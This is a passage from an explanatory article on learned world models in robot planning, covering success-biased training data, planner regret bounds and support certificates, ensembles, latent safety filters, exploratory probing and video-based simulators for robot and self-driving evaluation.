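Both corrections need failures in the data. The 540 successful films alone would look just like films from a town where both methods always work. Many collections of robot demonstrations also keep only successes, and a model trained on them may predict success whatever the robot does. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a case from WorldOracle, a benchmark that gives models real starting scenes and real action sequences. An arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the model's video showed the gripper lifting the fruit.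 On one set of recordings, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and only 45.4 for the object it was handling. O'Shei blames training data in which closing a gripper near an object nearly always ends in a grasp.

V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on recordings that included failures, and Yu and colleagues used alternative movements as training data whether or not those movements completed a task. Replanning also helps when a shove falls short.

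### Where the actions came from

None of these systems planned on a robot without recorded actions. V-JEPA 2-AC and the converted version of Cosmos used Droid to learn the effects of commands. Video Prediction Policy 2, *OpenWAM* and Praxis-1 learned actions from robot recordings after their video training. Even the YouTube-trained model of Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues relied on Droid's recorded actions for its controller.

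*CLAP* (Shorinwa, 2026) takes a similar approach at larger scale. The model first learns from unlabelled video of people and robots, using latent actions, and then learns to connect these actions to gripper movements. It can make predictions for real-world tasks without extra training on them, but only after the second stage, which again requires a record of what the robots did.

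## When can a planner safely trust a learned model?

A planner that searches for the action with the best predicted score tends to choose one whose score the model overestimates.

### How search finds a model's errors

Suppose 16 pushes are equally good, and the model's score for each differs from the true value by an independent, normally distributed error. The planner picks the push with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, that score is too high by about 1.8 standard deviations. This rises to about 2.6 with 128 pushes and about 3.2 with 800, the number V-JEPA 2-AC samples in each round. Similar pushes tend to have similar errors, which makes the real effect smaller.

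If the pushes really are equally good, prediction errors make the planner's forecast inaccurate but don't make its choice worse. Its choice suffers when predictions are less accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose 16 familiar pushes are each worth 80 points, and the errors in their predicted scores have a standard deviation of 5. Another 128 hard shoves, which never appear in the video, are each worth 50 points, with a standard deviation of 20. The highest predicted score will be about 80 + 1.8 × 5 = 89 for a push and about 50 + 2.6 × 20 = 102 for a shove, so the planner will almost always choose a shove and lose 30 points. With only 16 shoves, the highest predicted score for a shove would be about 86, and the planner would choose a push most of the time. A longer search with the same model can therefore produce a worse plan.

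### A bound on regret

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, use a formula that separates the sources of this loss. Let μ(x, a) be the true expected value of action a in scene x, û(x, a) the model's prediction, and δ = μ − û the error. A planner π chooses each action with some probability, and a subscript π marks an average over its choices. If a* is the best action, the planner's regret is

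E[μ(x, a*) − μ_π(x)] = E[û(x, a*) − û_π(x)] + E[δ(x, a*) − δ_π(x)].

The last term involves errors on actions that may be rare in the data. To connect it to the data, define the weight α_π(x, a) = π(a | x)/π_b(a | x), where π_b is the behavior policy. The weight is 10 if the planner chooses an action ten times as often as the people in the recordings did. With π* for the planner that always takes a*, the last term equals the average of (α_π* − α_π)δ over the training data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

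regret ≤ ε‖α_π* − α_π‖ + E[û(x, a*) − û_π(x)].

Here ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over the training data, and ε is the size of the model's error. Kim and colleagues first subtract each scene's average error across actions, because an error shared by every action can't change how the actions rank.

The first part of the bound is model error multiplied by a factor that measures lack of support. Suppose a slow push is best but the planner always shoves. If slow pushes make up a share p of the data and shoves the rest, this factor is √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)). It is 2 when the data are evenly split, 3.3 when one clip in ten shows a slow push, and 14 when one in 200 does. With a model error of ε = 0.03, the first part of the bound is 0.06, 0.10 and 0.43. So the same average error can be harmless or serious, which fits the earlier result that weak variation in actions magnifies errors.

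The second part is the predicted value that the planner gives up by not taking the best action. It can't be positive for a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action. Kim and colleagues mostly use a more cautious planner, which chooses each action with probability proportional to π_b(a | x) exp(û(x, a)/β). A large β keeps the planner's choices close to what people did, which lowers the first part of the bound but can raise the second. A small β makes them depend mostly on the predictions.

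### From the bound to a certificate

Nobody can compute this bound during planning, because it depends on the unknown best action. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the planner with each fixed action b in turn:

certificate(b) = E[û_π(x) − û(x, b)] − ε‖α_b − α_π‖.

This is the planner's predicted advantage over always taking b, minus an allowance for error and poor support. They estimate ε from recordings held out of training, and the weights from a model of people's habits. They certify the world model if the certificate for every action is above −τ, where τ is a small tolerance. They use a similar calculation for one scene to certify a single decision.

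If the model predicts that a shove beats a slow push by 0.2 and one clip in ten shows a slow push, the certificate is 0.2 − 0.10 = 0.10, and the shove passes. If only one clip in 200 shows a slow push, the certificate is 0.2 − 0.43 = −0.23, and the shove fails unless the tolerance is very loose. The shove may still be the better choice, but the data don't support relying on it.

The easiest of several possible remedies for a failed certificate is to retrain the model on the same recordings with more weight on rare actions. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) developed the method. If slow pushes make up 5% of the clips and should count for half, each gets a weight of 10. Dividing by a small estimated probability is unstable, so the method learns the weights directly. It also combines them with a separate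 model of outcomes, so that the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the outcome model. Good weights can then partly make up for a poor outcome model, and vice versa.

Reweighting can't help with an action that never occurs in the existing clips, so the planner has to carry out that action and record the results. Kim and colleagues allocate new clips by how far each action falls short of a minimum share. With 10,000 clips, 16 possible actions and a maximum weight of 20, the minimum share is 1/320, or about 31 clips, so an action with 11 clips is about 20 clips short.

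The third remedy is more computation. When several well-supported actions have scores too close to rank, the planner generates more videos of each and evaluates more candidate actions. Extra videos average out randomness in the predictions, but they can't correct an error that all the videos share.

### Results

The main tests used a small video model with 28 million parameters. In Language-Table, a simulated task, the planner chose a push to move a block towards a target. Kim and colleagues scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action averages 1. Certified decisions, which made up 22% of the total, had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. In another simulated task, where an arm pushes a block, the figures were 0.07 and 0.38.

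Video quality did not identify good decisions. Within any one trained model, how closely the generated frames matched the real ones was nearly uncorrelated with regret (about −0.03, compared with −0.40 for the certificate). When the team approved the 22% of decisions with the closest match, those decisions had a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the others.

The table gives average regret over four tasks. Low, partial and high support mean that 0.5%, 5% and 25% of recorded clips show an action other than the default.

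| Method | Low | Partial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More videos per action only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 300 new clips at low support only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Remedies chosen by the certificate | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Score by the worst generated video | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Cautious score from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

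At low support, new clips accounted for most of the reduction in regret, and reweighting lowered regret from 0.44 to 0.39. The last two rows also included the 300 clips. Adding more candidates did not help at low support. On Language-Table, raising the number from 16 to 128 left the standard model's regret between 0.75 and 0.77. At partial support, the same change lowered it from 0.45 to 0.30.

Where the new clips came from also mattered. On Language-Table at low support, 300 clips chosen to fill gaps lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number from the original behavior policy lowered it only to 0.38, as did clips from where the model was most uncertain.

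These results are strong evidence that support matters more than realism, but the certificate is strict. It approved 4% of decisions at low support and only 37% at high support, so a robot that acted only with approval would usually not act. The tests also covered one action per scene, without replanning. For the real Language-Table videos, nobody could try the alternative pushes, so a separate model scored them.

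### What the certificate can't detect

Kim and colleagues assume that the effects of actions are identifiable from the recordings. Hidden common causes violate this assumption, and the certificate does not detect the violation.

Take the closed boxes of two hidden weights again, and suppose that people now use the suction cup on every box they don't push. In the recordings, 90% of pushes succeed and 70% of drags do. Half the clips show each action, so the support factor is 2. Held-out recordings from the same people agree with the model, so suppose ε is 0.01. The certificate for pushing against dragging is

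0.9 − 0.7 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.18,

and the planner passes easily. But the arm can't feel the weight before choosing, so its pushes will succeed half the time, and its regret is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Collecting the arm's own pushes would reveal this, but the procedure collects clips only after the certificate fails.

The certificate also needs recorded actions because without them nobody can calculate how often people took each action. Latent actions are a poor substitute because the same push may get different codes depending on whether the box slides. Counting those codes would measure how often each outcome occurred and could make an untested command look well supported.

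Even a correct certificate concerns average value, so a constraint such as a limit on breakage needs its own check.

### Pessimism and ensembles

A simpler safeguard is to score each action by a cautious estimate instead of an average one. In the example with pushes and shoves, subtracting two standard deviations lowers the best push from 89 to 79 and the best shove from 102 to 62, so the planner chooses the push. This works when the planner's estimate of the size of its errors is roughly right.

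They are difficult to estimate. Scoring an action by the worst of several generated videos catches actions with unpredictable results. It doesn't catch mistakes that a model makes every time, like the one that showed a gripper lifting fruit it had missed. In the table, this rule did slightly worse than the standard planner with the same new clips, although that planner was already cautious because it stayed close to people's habits.

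Engineers can also estimate a model's uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions disagree. The models should agree where data are plentiful but may disagree where data are thin. A ten-model ensemble came closest to matching Kim and colleagues' full method, which uses one model.

But models trained on the same recordings all lack the information missing from those recordings. In the box example, all ten would predict that 90% of pushes succeed. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement in the ensemble stayed low inside the zone, and the car hit an obstacle.

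Disagreement can also fade during a long rollout while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested Dreamer, a widely used type of world model, on four simulated control tasks, with five predictors in each ensemble. When a 50-step rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The rollouts had drifted into situations that the model had often seen in training. They also overestimated rewards, probably because those situations were mostly successful ones. A planner using this model could therefore get a rollout that starts with high uncertainty but ends with a confident prediction of success that would never happen.

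Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signs: how much predictions varied between random seeds, how much a predicted state changed when the model decoded it into an image and encoded it again, and how much the prediction moved during the final denoising steps. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each sign's rank correlation with rollout quality was about 0.80 in absolute value.

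Both results can be right. Hansen and Wang's sequences were 24 frames long and came from the training tasks, while Berger and colleagues deliberately started some rollouts in unfamiliar states. A correlation of 0.80 also leaves exceptions, and a planner that compares thousands of candidates is likely to find them. If it rejects every candidate with a high warning sign, some of the remaining candidates will still have errors that produce no warning. Engineers should therefore test a warning sign on the actions a planner chooses, as well as on recorded ones.

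### Safety filters in a learned latent space

A safety filter checks each action just before the robot takes it and replaces it with a safer one if necessary. Older filters need equations for the robot and a precise description of what to avoid, which nobody has for spilled liquid or a falling stack. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead computes the filter using a world model's internal description of the scene.

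The filter needs a classifier, ℓ(z), that is positive for safe descriptions and negative for failures. Engineers train it on labelled examples of both. But a box sliding quickly towards the edge of a table is still on the table, so ℓ is positive even when nothing can stop the fall. The filter therefore also learns a value V that looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted description after action a. V is the worst moment on the safest available path, so for the sliding box it is already negative. If the robot's intended action leads to a V above a small margin, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the robot takes the action that keeps V as high as possible.

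This can catch a dangerous action several steps before the failure, but both ℓ and V inherit the world model's mistakes. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a model trained without any examples of a car entering a particular hazard. When the model simulated the car driving into that hazard, the simulated car jumped to a safe place. They therefore also treat any transition with high ensemble disagreement as a failure.

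One test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Over 1,000 starts, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter for known failures, and 20% when the filter also avoided uncertain transitions. Two methods that learned pessimistic values instead failed 33% and 41% of the time, so general caution worked less well here than identifying what to avoid. A filter using a different uncertainty measure cut failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished, compared with 8% for the filter that failed 20% of the time.

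Seo and colleagues choose the uncertainty threshold from held-out recordings so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This gives a statistical guarantee against too many false alarms, but not against missed hazards, because they have no sample of situations outside the recordings.

Cao and Bansal use the world model's errors instead of disagreement. At each step, they compare the predicted description with the one the encoder computes from the new camera frame. They find the lowest V within a certain distance of the next prediction, and the filter acts on that worst case. The distance grows after large errors and shrinks after a run of small ones. If the encoder's description falls outside the distance, the step counts as a miss. Each miss changes the setting that controls the distance four times as much as a hit changes it back, which is meant to keep misses to about one step in five.

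In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the car steered away in time. The team also ran 480 trials on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded movements that had succeeded or failed. When the model received out-of-date camera frames, the method rescued twice as many of the failing runs as the best competing filter. But the method responds only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it starts with its widest allowed distance, which is based on earlier recordings. If the arm's first shove sends a surprisingly light box off the table, the error appears too late to prevent the fall.

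A filter can also fail because the internal description leaves out the hazard. A robot senses its own position directly, but an obstacle may appear only in the camera image, and a description trained for planning may omit it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares such a description with a separate one of 20 numbers, trained only on safety labels. At the same rate of missed hazards, the filter using the separate description blocked about half as many safe actions. Better descriptions don't help when the camera can't see the hazard, such as glassware in a closed box. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that filters can produce unsafe behaviour in such cases.

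### Testing the box before committing

The robot can often get the missing information by tapping the box gently first. Suppose a light tap slides it 2 cm. The box's initial speed is proportional to the strength of the tap, and the distance it slides is proportional to the square of that speed. To move the box the remaining 28 cm, which is 14 times as far, the robot must tap it √14 ≈ 3.7 times as hard. The robot doesn't need to know the mass or the friction separately.

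A box twice as heavy would get half the speed from the first tap and slide only 0.5 cm. It would then need a tap about 7.7 times as strong as the first to cover the other 29.5 cm. Without the test tap, an arm set for the heavier box would have sent the lighter one about 118 cm, probably off the table.

The test tap has to be safe for every box the arm might be facing. If the lightest plausible box had a quarter of the expected mass, the tap would send it 16 times as far, or 32 cm instead of 2. A smaller tap is safer but gives a less accurate measurement. If the camera can be off by 2 mm, the measurement of a 2 cm slide can be off by 10%, which becomes nearly 3 cm over the remaining distance. For a 0.5 cm slide, the error can reach 40%. Several taps of increasing strength are therefore better than one test followed by one big push.

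Gentle contact reveals hidden weights and unusual friction. It also reveals the confounding that invalidates the certificate, because the arm now selects the action. It misses effects that appear only at higher forces. A tall box may slide when tapped but tip over when shoved, and a bucket of water inside may not slosh until the box moves quickly. Gentle contact can also miss a change in friction halfway across the table.

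Hansen and Wang tested a bolder kind of probing. For each of ten unfamiliar simulated tasks, they collected 50 runs by choosing actions that their warning signs marked as hard to predict, then continued training the model. Planning performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 when they used expert runs. Random actions lowered it to 0.23. But in a real kitchen, the least predictable actions may include pushing a glass over the edge, so data collection needs its own safety limit. Kim and colleagues' rule for filling gaps doesn't include one, even though an action may be missing from the recordings because people knew it was dangerous.

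### Video models as test grounds

Engineers can also use a video model to test a robot without letting the model choose the actions. The robot's policy, the network that controls its movements, responds to generated camera frames, and the video model predicts what happens next. Because the test is simulated, mistakes made during it cause no physical damage.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind. The team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on a large set of robot recordings so that it could predict four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. They compared it with over 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of the robot's policy and five tasks.

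On 80 familiar combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their real success rates. The team then edited the starting images to add new backgrounds, distracting toys or unfamiliar objects, and recreated these scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, simulated and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower the success rate most.

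This is good evidence for comparing policies, but it isn't enough for setting safety limits, which concern how often something happens. A simulator that halved every success rate would still correlate perfectly with reality.

Choromanski and colleagues also searched for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it when told to close the laptop. The team then recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

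A hazard found this way is useful because engineers can confirm it, but finding no hazards is much weaker evidence of safety. The experiments don't measure how many real hazards the simulator missed. It still has trouble with contact and small objects, which sometimes appear from nowhere, and its episodes last only eight seconds, which leaves out hazards that develop slowly. Suppose a policy causes a harmful collision once in 1,000 attempts, but the simulator shows only one in ten of those collisions. A million simulated attempts will give a precise estimate of one in 10,000, and running more won't correct it. Real trials don't have this bias, but they are slow. After 80 trials without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% at the usual 95% confidence level.

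Self-driving cars need to be tested on much rarer events. Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Further training taught it to generate camera images together with readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can add a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant, or replay a recorded drive with different steering and braking. For example, they can check whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. Waymo's announcement includes no figures on how often simulated outcomes match real ones.

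Internet video can support some of these tests better than others. It shows what elephants look like from many angles, so a generated elephant is a reasonable test of whether the car detects a large animal and starts to brake. The video is much weaker evidence of what an elephant does when a car stops three metres away. Film of floods shows how the water looks, but usually not how deep it is or how much grip the tyres have. The generators tested in *What-If World* mostly failed to show the effect of less friction, though Waymo's model was not among them.

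Replaying a recorded drive with a different decision has the same problem as planning. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by early 2026. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would appear about 20 times in those records. If the car braked in 19 of them and swerved in one, engineers would have a single example of what swerving does. They could generate thousands of videos of the car swerving, but all would depend on that example and whatever the model learned elsewhere. Yielding also has a hidden cause if the car gave way because another driver seemed aggressive in a way the simulator doesn't reproduce. In a replay where the car doesn't yield, the simulated driver might stop when the real one would have hit it.
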